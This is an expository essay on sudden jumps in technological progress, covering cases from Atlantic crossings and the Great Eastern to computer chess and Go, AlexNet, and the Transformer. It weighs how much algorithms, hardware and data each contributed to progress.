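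### Crossing a range threshold

Most of the ten events had little to do with new scientific ideas. In 1909 the fastest liners crossed the Atlantic at about 26 knots, and their speed had been rising by 0.22 knots a year since 1841. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a modified bomber at 106 knots. The extra 80 knots equaled about 361 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the ten years since the last record gives the 351 years that AI Impacts reports.

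The Atlantic speed record jumped in 1919 because aeroplanes could finally fly far enough to cross, not because they had suddenly become faster. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of the 1909 liners, so it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend if it had been able to cross the ocean. But early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing takes some 1,600 miles. Sixteen years of improvements in speed therefore showed up in the record all at once.

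The threshold is even sharper for ballistic missiles. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so its speed at the start determines how far it travels. Grace estimates that crossing the Atlantic at its narrowest takes about 7,000 knots. The fastest aeroplane in the earlier trend reached 288 knots. Any missile that could cross would therefore have far exceeded that speed, and the Soviet R-7 of 1957 travelled at around 10,000 knots. It cut the minimum time for delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

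People could have predicted this jump, but not from the record for crossing the Atlantic alone. Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, so anyone tracking rocket speeds could have estimated when rockets would reach intercontinental range.

Telegraphs already worked on land before 1858, when a cable first connected Europe and North America. The cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, while a ship took more than a week. For messages longer than about 1,400 words, the ship was faster. Measured by the time to send 140 characters, the cable was therefore a jump equal to two thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, but there was no jump in the time to send a long report. The cable failed after about a month, and it took eight years to get another one working, mostly because the project lacked support.

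### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of curve

The *Great Eastern*, a passenger steamship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts lacked a complete record of the world's largest ships, so it used Royal Navy warships instead. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend in their size.

Warships had been growing faster than an exponential, though. Their size fits a *hyperbolic* curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, in this case the late 1860s. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. This doesn't show that the jump was small, because the curve predicted infinitely large ships within about a decade, so no ship could have been much more than a decade early. The curve was also a poor forecast, since by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

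Sempere, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, checked the case independently, using length instead of weight. At 211 metres, the *Great Eastern* was almost twice as long as earlier ships, and no ship exceeded it until 1899. He therefore puts the jump at about 40 years, based on when competitors caught up rather than on a fitted curve. The three estimates for this ship range from 12 to 400 years.

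Sempere found the same problem in records for travelling around the world. He fitted one trend to the travel time and another to its logarithm, which counts every halving of the time as the same amount of progress.

| Change | Year | Jump using time | Jump using the logarithm of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular liners and trains | 1870 | 740 years | 1,986 years |
| Aeroplane | 1931 | 11 years | 40.5 years |
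| Yuri Gagarin's spaceflight | 1961 | 1 year | 27.5 years |

The logarithm of journey time is the better choice here, because the plain trend would soon have predicted negative journey times. On the plain trend, the first human spaceflight was barely ahead of schedule. Sempere also warns against drawing base rates from the *Great Eastern*, since he heard about it because it was surprising.

The ship was a commercial failure. It apparently never filled its cargo holds, and its owners lost money for years before selling it to lay the 1866 telegraph cable. A record like this shows that somebody was willing to pay for something extreme. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from about 75 miles away, was similar. Its shells rose about 42 kilometres, but it was only accurate enough to hit a city, and its main purpose was to frighten people.

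The George Washington Bridge is a mixed case. It nearly doubled the record span, and its unusually thin deck came from a new theory of bridge design. It also linked New York City with New Jersey, where demand for a crossing was enormous.

### Celebrated inventions without a clear jump

Penicillin transformed medicine, and syphilis was one of its main early uses. Yet AI Impacts found no sudden drop in US syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015 equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. Deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been widely used. Doctors already had a drug nicknamed the "magic bullet", and penicillin does not seem to have been much more effective than that drug for patients who completed their treatment. But penicillin was far less unpleasant, so patients were more likely to take it. A measure of the total burden of treatment might show a clearer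 gain, but AI Impacts had no good data on this.

Penicillin also needed more work after its discovery. Alexander Fleming insisted it was suitable only for surface infections, and Howard Florey and Ernst Chain had to pursue it as an injectable drug.

Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 has a reputation as a sudden jump. According to the best available figures, the cotton one worker could clean in a day rose from 125 pounds in 1788 to 333 pounds in 1795. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled 10 to 25 years of progress at the earlier rate, but does not consider it robust. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to have made jumps of over a thousand years each, though missing records of earlier machines could explain those. American cotton production was already rising extremely fast before Whitney's gin and continued on the same trend afterwards. People kept using other methods for at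 least sixty years.

A famous invention can be important without producing a jump, especially if its field is already improving quickly. Historians and schoolbooks tend to describe the version that spread and leave out the earlier machines that made it possible, which makes the famous one look more sudden.

### Which measures jump

Jumps were far more common in trends that AI Impacts classed as product features, meaning useful qualities that are not the whole point of a product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends had 73 of the 88 jumps, or 4.6 per trend, compared with about 0.7 per trend for the other 22. Six trends tracked something close to a product's main purpose, such as how much cotton a gin could clean. They had two jumps in total, neither as large as a century of progress.

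AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress is steady when people care a lot about a measure, because they search hard for improvements and find many small ones. A neglected measure can stay flat until somebody has a reason to improve it. The cost of explosives fits this account, but six trends are too few to establish it. Several product-feature trends also cover the same few objects, which inflates their count.

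### Whether faster progress follows a jump

Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress. In 14 of those 15, a change coincided with a jump. If the relationship is real, a jump is a warning that more fast progress may follow. Grace calls the relationship a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it.

Part of the overlap may come from how the researchers measured jumps. Suppose a record that has been rising by one unit a year begins rising by five. With data for every year, the first faster point is only four years ahead of the old trend, too little to count as a jump. With data once a decade, the next point is 50 units higher instead of 10, so the same change looks like a 40-year jump. AI Impacts' figures for book production come at intervals of 50 or 100 years. They show jumps around the time of the printing press, but the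 change in growth rate is clearer, with the doubling time for the number of books falling from 104 years to 43.

The superconductor case does not have this problem, because its two records were only a year apart. Another good example is the British Fairey Delta 2, which raised the airspeed record by 310 miles per hour in 1956. This put the record 19 years ahead of the trend, and the average yearly gain then rose from 16 miles per hour to 129.

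Such accelerations plausibly happen because, as *observed patterns around major technological advancements* points out, engineers usually neglect many easy improvements in the first version of a device, and it is easier to learn how to improve something once it exists. Nuclear weapons went from bulky bombs of about 25 kilotons to artillery shells of 15 kilotons and devices of 25 megatons in less than ten years. The author gives computer hardware as a counterexample, since its progress stayed remarkably smooth through major changes in the underlying technology. A commenter objected that the author had drawn his examples largely from a collection of suspected jumps, and the author agreed that this was basically right.

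Progress can also stall for a long time after a jump. After the Pyramid of Djoser, Egyptian builders raised the height record to 146.5 metres within about a hundred years. Nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, nearly four thousand years later.

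## Computer chess and Go

For decades, people have measured how well programs play chess and Go, so these games are good places to look for jumps too small to count in AI Impacts' survey.

### Elo ratings and fixed hardware

An Elo rating rises when a player wins and falls when the player loses. Only differences between ratings matter. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

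$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%.

A chess program can gain rating points from better ideas or from a faster computer. In the 1970s Ken Thompson tried to isolate the effect of speed by playing versions of his program Belle against each other. Each extra level of moves that Belle searched was worth about 200 points, up to a rating of 2,000. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013) also cites an estimate that searching one level deeper requires a computer six times as fast. Together, these figures imply that each doubling of speed is worth nearly 80 points. Ratings will therefore rise on a list where the hardware improves over time, even if nobody has a new idea.

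### The chess trend and the jump of 2008

The best chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over the four decades before Grace's report. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other. It finds one notable departure from the trend between 1984 and 2018, a jump in 2008 equal to four years' worth of progress. Elsewhere, AI Impacts dates what is evidently the same jump to 2007 and puts it at a little over five years' worth.

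Much of that jump came from hardware. In 2008 the association moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and the average program on its list gained 120 points. Rybka 3, a strong new program, joined the list at the same time.

Two other lists, CCRL and CEGT, did not change their hardware then, so they show what Rybka 3 contributed. According to rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year*, the top single-processor rating rose by 87 points on CCRL and 107 on CEGT in 2008. This put the top programs about one year ahead of a trend of 50 points a year. Neither list's top rating rose in 2009, so by the end of that year the programs were back near the trend.

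Grace saw almost no progress after Rybka 3, but the rating lists had been changing their calculations. On CEGT, all the top programs' ratings fell by around 200 points at once in 2012. Later figures from rebel13.nl show progress resuming in 2010.

### Neural evaluation in Stockfish

A chess program searches through possible moves and replies, then scores the positions it reaches. Stockfish, a leading open-source program, used to score them with a formula written by experts. In August 2020 its developers added a small neural network, trained on millions of positions that a moderately deep search had scored. Only part of the network needs updating after each move, so it runs quickly on an ordinary processor. The idea came from programs for shogi, or Japanese chess.

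Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports what is in effect an ablation, in which a version with neural scoring played a version with handwritten scoring on equal terms. The neural version was ahead by 93 Elo points over 60,000 games on one processor thread and 89 points over 40,000 games on eight. Stockfish gained about 80 points a year over the five years to 2021, so the network was worth a little over a year of progress.

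The public rating lists differ on the size of the jump. The top single-processor rating on CEGT rose by 125 points in 2020, which put it 1.7 years ahead of that list's trend since 2006. On CCRL it rose by 38 points, which is not a jump. The two lists use different statistical methods, and a suggestion reported on rebel13.nl is that CCRL's method gives draws too much weight. Neither list shows a lasting change in the rate of improvement by October 2021, when the figures end.

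Software's long-run contribution is clearer. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* finds that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needs 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Affordable processors became about eight times faster over the same period. Better software was therefore worth five doublings of computing power, compared with about three from hardware.

### Hardware and algorithms in six domains

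Grace compared how much hardware and algorithms contributed to progress in six areas: logic problems, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. In many of these areas, algorithms contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as hardware. Most improvements were incremental, and progress was fairly smooth from year to year.

Individual examples can make progress look much faster than competition results do. In competitions, programs for solving logic problems improved by 5% to 15% a year, but one researcher's collection includes a problem that took more than 3,000 seconds to solve in 1994 and a hundredth of a second in 1996. He had chosen his examples to illustrate fast progress. Grace trusts competitions more because their organisers pick the problems before anyone knows which ones programs will get better at solving.

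### Monte Carlo tree search

Go players place stones on a 19×19 board. The game has many more possible moves than chess, and nobody had found a reliable formula for scoring an unfinished game. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, says that faster processors did little to strengthen Go programs between about 2000 and 2006.

Monte Carlo tree search changed this in 2006. Rémi Coulom gave the method its name, and Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári supplied UCT, a rule for deciding which moves to examine. The program builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating four steps, often thousands of times per move:

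1. Start from the current position and follow the tree, using the rule to choose each move.
2. On reaching the edge of the tree, add a new position.
3. Play the game to the end from there with random or nearly random moves.
4. Record the result for every move along the path.

It then plays the move it has tried most often. At each point in the tree, UCT chooses the move with the highest value of

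$$\frac{w}{n} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where *n* is how often the program has tried the move, *w* is how many of those games it won, *N* is the total number of tries from that position, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours neglected moves. With *c* at 1, a move that has won 60 games out of 100 gets 0.82, while one that has won 5 out of 10 gets 1.19. The program tries the less-tested move next, even though its record is worse.

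Randomly played games are poor Go, but a finished game is easy to score, so the program no longer needs a formula for judging unfinished games. Extra processors can play more games at once, so the method's advantage over older programs grew as hardware improved. MoGo used an extended version of the method to become the first program to reach master level on a small 9×9 board (Gelly and Silver, 2011, *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*).

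### Whether Go improved faster after 2006

Amateur Go ranks rise from about 30 kyu to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upward. Each rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone for the weaker player. Grace finds that programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, both before and after Monte Carlo tree search.

Progress was less regular over shorter periods. In the 1990s, the handicap that programs needed to beat strong young players fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but at another point it stayed the same for three years. In *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, yoyoma dates the first program to hold 3 dan consistently on the KGS Go server to August 2010, and reports one at 5 dan less than a year later. The forum thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012) dates the first 6 dan program to March 2012. Programs therefore gained three ranks in 19 months, but the next rank took almost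 four years.

The ranks therefore show no lasting change in the rate of progress, although the early data is poor because programs seldom played in human tournaments. They also can't show what would have happened without Monte Carlo tree search. Progress might have slowed if older programs could no longer make good use of faster processors. The new method may therefore have been important for maintaining the old rate, even though it didn't visibly change the trend.

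### AlphaGo and its successors

AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, combined this kind of search with two neural networks. The *policy network* estimates how promising each move in a position is. DeepMind trained it first on human games from KGS and then by having it play against itself. The *value network* estimates the chance of winning from a position. The search used the policy network to decide which moves to explore, and scored the resulting positions using the value network and simulated games. DeepMind reported that its networks, without any lookahead, played about as well as the best earlier programs that used search.

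In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games, although Fan won two of five faster informal ones. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016.

AlphaGo Zero (2017) dropped the human games, handwritten Go features and random playouts, and merged AlphaGo's two networks into one. It learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. The World Economic Forum (2017) reported that after three days of training, and with less computing power, it beat the original AlphaGo 100–0. AlphaZero then removed the remaining parts specific to Go, and the same method learned chess, shogi and Go from their rules.

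### How far ahead of the trend AlphaGo was

Published estimates of how far AlphaGo jumped ahead of the trend in computer Go range from about ten years to none. ARK Invest's *AlphaGo Beating Lee Sedol* equates the jump to ten years of progress with earlier techniques. Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written just before the match with Lee, thinks AlphaGo was "perhaps" a few years ahead. He also notes that Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go within four years, which was only a year too early.

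The choice of trend explains much of this disagreement. computer-go.info treats a top professional like Lee as equal to an amateur 9 dan. If programs had gained one rank a year after reaching 6 dan in March 2012, they would have reached 9 dan in March 2015, a year before AlphaGo beat Lee. But progress on KGS had slowed, and the best program only briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. At the average pace since March 2012, the last two ranks would have taken more than seven years, but AlphaGo beat Lee within two months. The conversion between ranks is rough, and beating Lee only gives a lower limit on AlphaGo's strength.

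| Basis of the estimate | Adjusted for hardware? | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| ARK Invest, improvement on earlier techniques | No | 10 years |
| KGS ranks, slow trend of 2012–2016 | No | about 7½ years |
| Brundage, reported performance | No | perhaps a few years |
| Yamashita, trend up to 2011 | No | none, about a year late |
| Brundage, AlphaGo on one small machine | Largely | little or none |

Hardware accounts for much of the rest. AlphaGo used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors against Fan Hui. Brundage found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, although one from Facebook used 64 graphics processors. Going from 36 to 1,202 takes five doublings, or about ten years if processing power doubles every two years. Google's spending could therefore have provided the equivalent of a decade of hardware progress at once, which matches the largest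 estimate of the jump.

DeepMind's tests suggest that much of AlphaGo's lead over earlier Go programs came from hardware. With 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the leading programs, Crazy Stone and Zen. With more hardware, the same software rose from about 2,200, an amateur rating, to well over 3,000, a professional one. AlphaGo also had a team of 15 to 20 people, far more than earlier Go programs.

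But this does not show that the ideas contributed little. Crazy Stone might have gained much less from a thousand processors, and Brundage suggests running it on a comparable cluster to find out. AlphaGo Zero's win with less computing power is also strong evidence that better methods mattered. The new ideas may have helped a little on one machine and a lot on a cluster, in which case their effect can't be measured as a single number of years.

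AI Impacts once listed progress in Go, adjusted for hardware improvements, as a "particularly important" case to check, in a project list quoted in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. Its survey of technology trends did not include that case.

### One system for many games

Some people argue that AlphaZero's real jump was in playing several different games with the same system. AI Impacts says it has not investigated this, but suggests that few people may have tried to improve on that measure, which would make a sudden gain less surprising. It would expect more jumps around general AI if AlphaZero turned out to have made a substantial jump on a measure people had already been trying to improve.

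The claim also depends on what counts as one system. AlphaZero used one learning method but trained a separate network for each game, so its chess network could not play Go. Brundage had earlier described AlphaGo and similar work as progress towards general methods for building narrow systems. A general system would need, among other things, to transfer what it learns from one task to another.

### What games can tell us about general AI

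Neural networks are the best candidate for an insight that changed the rate of progress in Go. Programmers began considering them in late 2014, and Facebook's program gained two or three ranks in a few months, before DeepMind announced AlphaGo's victory. But ranks based on games against people stop being useful once programs beat everyone, so they can't be used to measure how long the faster progress lasted. In chess, adding a neural network to Stockfish produced a jump equal to less than two years of progress, even on the rating list that shows the larger gain.

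Games also suit self-play unusually well. A program can simulate every move perfectly, play as many practice games as its computers can run, and determine with certainty who won. A program learning to run a company or do biology has none of these advantages, so AlphaGo Zero's three days of training are a poor guide to how quickly one idea could transform such work.

The effect of money may be the part of the Go record most relevant to general AI. Progress before AlphaGo came mostly from individuals and small groups, so the trend was no basis for predicting what a large company would achieve. Developers of general AI already spend heavily on computing, which leaves less room for a similar jump.

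## Image recognition and the AlexNet result of 2012

AI Impacts' survey found no jump of even ten years' progress in image recognition, although the field produced one of the most famous breakthroughs in AI. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin. Within two years almost every competitor was using the same kind of system.

### The ImageNet contest

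ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs, which online workers helped sort into about 22,000 categories. Its creators ran a yearly contest on part of the collection from 2010 to 2017. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. Each team trained a program on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then ran it on new ones whose labels the organisers withheld. The program could give five answers per photograph, chosen from 1,000 categories, and it made an error only if all five were wrong. The extra answers help because a photograph can show several things but has only one official label.

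| Year | Winner | Error | Fall from the previous year's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% |

The 2015 figure comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook that puts a trained person's error at about 5%.

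The runner-up in 2012 had an error of 26.2%, so AlexNet won by almost ten percentage points. The winning margin had been about five points in each of the two previous years, and it was about one point in 2013. The AlexNet paper gives the winning error as 15.3%, but that figure is for an entry trained on extra photographs.

### How far ahead of the trend AlexNet was

Before 2012 the contest had only two winning scores, so the earlier trend is a line through two points. The error fell by 2.4 percentage points between them. AlexNet lowered it by another 9.4 points in one year, which would have taken almost four years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore puts AlexNet about three years ahead of the earlier trend, or four years if the trend is in the logarithm of the error and six if it is in the reciprocal. AI Impacts considers the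 last two estimates more plausible, because cutting the error from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

Even the two points are not strictly comparable, because the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories between 2010 and 2011. They removed some categories, such as "New Zealand beach", that were hard to locate within a picture. If easier categories produced half of that year's improvement, the estimate rises from three years to nearly seven. The evidence that AlexNet was better than earlier systems is much clearer. A version of it had an error rate of 17.0% on the 2010 test photographs, compared with 28.2% for that year's winner.

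Progress after 2012 matters more than the size of that year's jump. The error fell by a similar proportion in each of the four years from 2012 to 2015, which looks like a change of rate. The 2012 drop stands out only in percentage points, because the error fell by just three to five points in each of the next three years. If the error had kept falling by 9% a year, as it did in 2011, going from 25.8% to 3.57% would have taken about 22 years instead of four. The lowest error was therefore about four years ahead of the old trend in 2012 and 18 years ahead by 2015. Both figures depend on a single year of earlier progress, but that year would have to be very unrepresentative to reverse the conclusion.

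### What AlexNet was made of

Most earlier entries used hand-written rules to turn small patches of a photograph into lists of numbers, called features, and then learned to sort those lists into categories. AlexNet learned its features directly from the pixels.

AlexNet was a *convolutional network*, a design that Yann LeCun and colleagues had used to read handwritten postcodes in 1989. Each layer has small filters that slide across the image and respond to a pattern wherever it appears. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. Because a filter uses the same weights everywhere, the network has far fewer weights to learn than an ordinary network with layers of similar size.

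Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a version with eight layers and 60 million parameters. They trained it for five to six days on two graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once. They also report what several of the components contributed:

| Component | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| A simpler response function for each neuron, max(0, *x*) | A small test network learned six times faster |
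| Two processors, allowing a larger network | Error 1.2 points lower |
| Scaling each neuron's response by those of its neighbours | Error 1.2 points lower |
| Summarising overlapping patches | Error 0.3 points lower |
| Training on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph | Without it, they would have needed a much smaller network |
| *Dropout*, switching off a random half of the neurons in some layers at each training step | Without it, the network overfitted badly |

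A network overfits when it learns details of its training examples that don't help with new ones. The three gains with figures total 2.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the margin over the runner-up. Gains measured separately may not add up when combined, and the components without figures may well have been the most important. Krizhevsky and colleagues say they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older response functions.

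### Whether the decisive step was an idea

This happened around 2012 because labelled datasets had grown and processors had become faster. Until shortly before then, labelled collections had held only tens of thousands of images, and convolutional networks had required too much computation to train at large scale on detailed photographs. Krizhevsky and colleagues expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

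But these resources don't explain why AlexNet won. Its rivals had the same 1.2 million photographs, and some also had graphics processors. In 2011, the University of Amsterdam's team used one to train a system with hand-designed features. The system won that year's contest for locating objects, but the team's error in the contest for naming them was 31.0%. The hardware was much more useful to someone who had chosen the right kind of program.

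The newer training techniques also mattered. Andrej Karpathy tested this in 2022 by rebuilding LeCun's 1989 network and adding modern techniques, including dropout and the simpler response function. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) reports that he cut the network's error by more than half without using more computing or data. He also tried a miniature version of a much newer design, the Vision Transformer, but it performed poorly when limited to the computing used by the 1989 network. So although some modern ideas would have helped in 1989, others need more computing to be useful.

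If there was a single insight, it was probably Ilya Sutskever's. According to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025), he believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and that ImageNet was a chance to show it. In 2011 he persuaded Alex Krizhevsky, a fellow student at the University of Toronto, to train one on ImageNet. Krizhevsky spent the next year refining and retraining the network. Their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, told the museum that "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work".

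The main idea was the judgement that an old design would work far better at a scale nobody had properly tried. That judgement could not have produced the same result in 1989. It was still unusual in 2011, when the photographs had been available for two years and most specialists were working on something else.

### How the field changed

The winning error rate fell by about a third in 2012, but researchers' choice of methods changed almost completely over the next two years. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) finds no deep learning systems (neural networks with many layers) among the 2010 and 2011 contest entries, and only AlexNet in 2012. By 2014 nearly all entries used deep learning. LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio later said that most researchers in computer vision and machine learning had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks before the 2012 contest.

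The contest also grew, from 21 teams in its first three years combined to 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014. The faster fall in error therefore came from both a better method and many more researchers working on it, and the contest results can't show how much each contributed.

The design also spread to harder tasks. In the contest for finding every object in a photograph, the winning score rose from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014. Part of the rise came from more training data, but Russakovsky and colleagues tested several systems with and without the extra data and found that each addition raised the score by only about one to four points. They therefore credit most of the rise to better algorithms.

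After AlexNet, Google bought the company that Hinton and his two students had started. Private investment in AI startups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, according to figures collected in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Over the same period, the computing used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. Nobody can say how much of this growth was due to AlexNet, since later successes such as AlphaGo also attracted attention.

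### The falling cost of matching AlexNet

Contest results reflect better methods as well as larger networks and more computing. Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, separated these factors by holding accuracy fixed. They trained their own copy of AlexNet, which had a top-five error of 20.9%, and measured how much training compute later networks needed to match that accuracy. They calculated the compute by multiplying the operations per photograph by the number of photographs in the training set and the number of passes needed.

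| Network | Year | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Total reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogLeNet needed more than twice as many operations per pass as AlexNet, but only an eleventh of the passes. By 2019 the compute required had fallen by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Hardware improving at the rate of Moore's law would have become 11 times as efficient over the same period.

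None of these networks was far ahead of the trend. GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold gain was the largest single step, worth 34 months of progress at the average rate. It came about two years after AlexNet, so it was less than a year ahead of the trend. The improvement across these networks came from several ideas, including *batch normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, and *residual connections*, which let signals skip past layers. Batch normalisation had cut the compute needed in an earlier test by a factor of 14. Hernandez and Brown ran only a few ablations, so their division of the credit is partly guesswork.

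The 44-fold figure also depends on small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. A smoother training schedule for the later networks often made them look two to four times as efficient.

More importantly for the question of sudden insights, the measurement starts with AlexNet and so leaves out AlexNet's own gain. Including it would require estimating how much computing the older, hand-designed systems would have needed to match AlexNet, if they could have matched it at all. Hernandez and Brown suggest that the first system to achieve something new might represent a gain of 100-fold or more, but they base this on general considerations, not on a measurement of AlexNet.

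### Dividing the credit between algorithms, computing and data

Erdil and Besiroglu used published results instead of retraining networks. They extended a dataset of 124 image recognition models and fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on *effective compute* and *effective data*. Effective compute grows when researchers use more computing or when better algorithms make the same computing go further. On a logarithmic scale it is

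$$C = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}}(\text{year} - 2012) + \alpha_{\text{compute}}\ln(\text{compute}).$$

The second term represents better algorithms. The time it takes this term to add as much as a doubling of computing would is

$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{compute}}}{\alpha_{\text{year}}}\ln 2 \approx \frac{0.154}{0.159} \times 0.69 \approx 0.67 \text{ years},$$

or about eight months. When they refitted the formula to many random resamplings of the data, the average was nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25. Hernandez and Brown's 16 months is well inside that range.

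They then compared pairs of networks and divided the improvement from one to the other among algorithms, computing and data. Each factor's contribution depends on the order in which the factors are added. Better algorithms, for instance, may appear to contribute more if the extra computing is already in place. The researchers therefore averaged each factor's contribution over every possible order, which gives figures called *Shapley values*.

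| Comparison | Algorithms | Computing | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

ResNet-50 belongs to the same family as the 2015 winner, and the other three are later networks. Algorithms contributed most in the years just after AlexNet, while computing and data became more important later. This pattern is consistent with researchers quickly making easy improvements to a newly popular design, then spending more heavily on scale.

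The formula assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress, so it can't show whether the pace changed. Erdil and Besiroglu chose that assumption because they had too few models, especially from the early years, to estimate each year separately. They warn against concluding that the real pace was constant.

The halving time also depends on the target accuracy. In their model, it is 7.7 months for networks that get 60% of photographs right on the first guess, but less than three weeks at 88%. The early designs would need enormous amounts of computing to reach 88%, so almost any later improvement looks huge. The effect is small at ordinary levels of accuracy. Hernandez and Brown repeated their measurement at the accuracy of ResNet-50 and got 17 months instead of 16.

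Both estimates describe a period that ended years ago, but researchers still use them for vision. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cite the 44-fold fall. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the nine-month halving time, which is close to its 8.4-month figure for language models.

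## The Transformer and how its advantage grew with computing power

In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the Transformer, a network design that replaced almost all earlier designs for language modelling within a few years. It was a turning point much like AlexNet, and may be the best candidate for a software epiphany in the history of AI. But on very small models it beats the older design by less than a factor of ten, and most of its measured advantage seems to have come later, as developers used more computing power.

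### From one token at a time to all at once

Before 2017, most of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. At each token, learned filters called gates determine how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add. Everything the network may need later has to fit into that memory, so details from far back in the text tend to fade. The network also can't start on token 500 until it has finished token 499, so a chip built to do thousands of calculations at once can't process the tokens in parallel.

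The Transformer has no running memory of this kind. It uses *self-attention*, in which each token draws directly on all the tokens before it. For every token, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the key of each earlier token, and the better the match, the more of that earlier token's value it mixes in:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

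Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of the query and key lists. The weights *w* add up to 1 for each token. In "the cup fell off the table and it broke", the token "it" can take most of its new content from "cup", no matter how many words separate them.

During training the whole text is available, so a Transformer can process every position at once. For a text of 1,000 tokens, an LSTM layer needs 1,000 steps, one after another. A self-attention layer needs only a small, fixed number of steps, although they include about half a million comparisons between tokens. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, attribute the Transformer's strength at large scale to this parallelism. They also think the extra comparisons explain why an earlier study of speech models found LSTMs more efficient at small scale.

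Parallel training takes less time but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. A compute-equivalent gain measures only savings in arithmetic, so it misses part of the Transformer's advantage, which was that it made far more computing practical to use in a training run of reasonable length.

### One insight or several

Attention began as an addition to older networks. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added it to translation networks that compressed a whole sentence into a list of numbers of fixed length before translating it. With attention, the network could use every word of the original as it produced each word of the translation. Over the next three years other researchers applied attention within a single text, usually alongside an LSTM or a similar network.

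The Transformer also borrowed residual connections, which came from image recognition, and layer normalisation, a 2016 variant of batch normalisation. Layer normalisation had already allowed an LSTM to finish training in about 60% of the usual number of steps.

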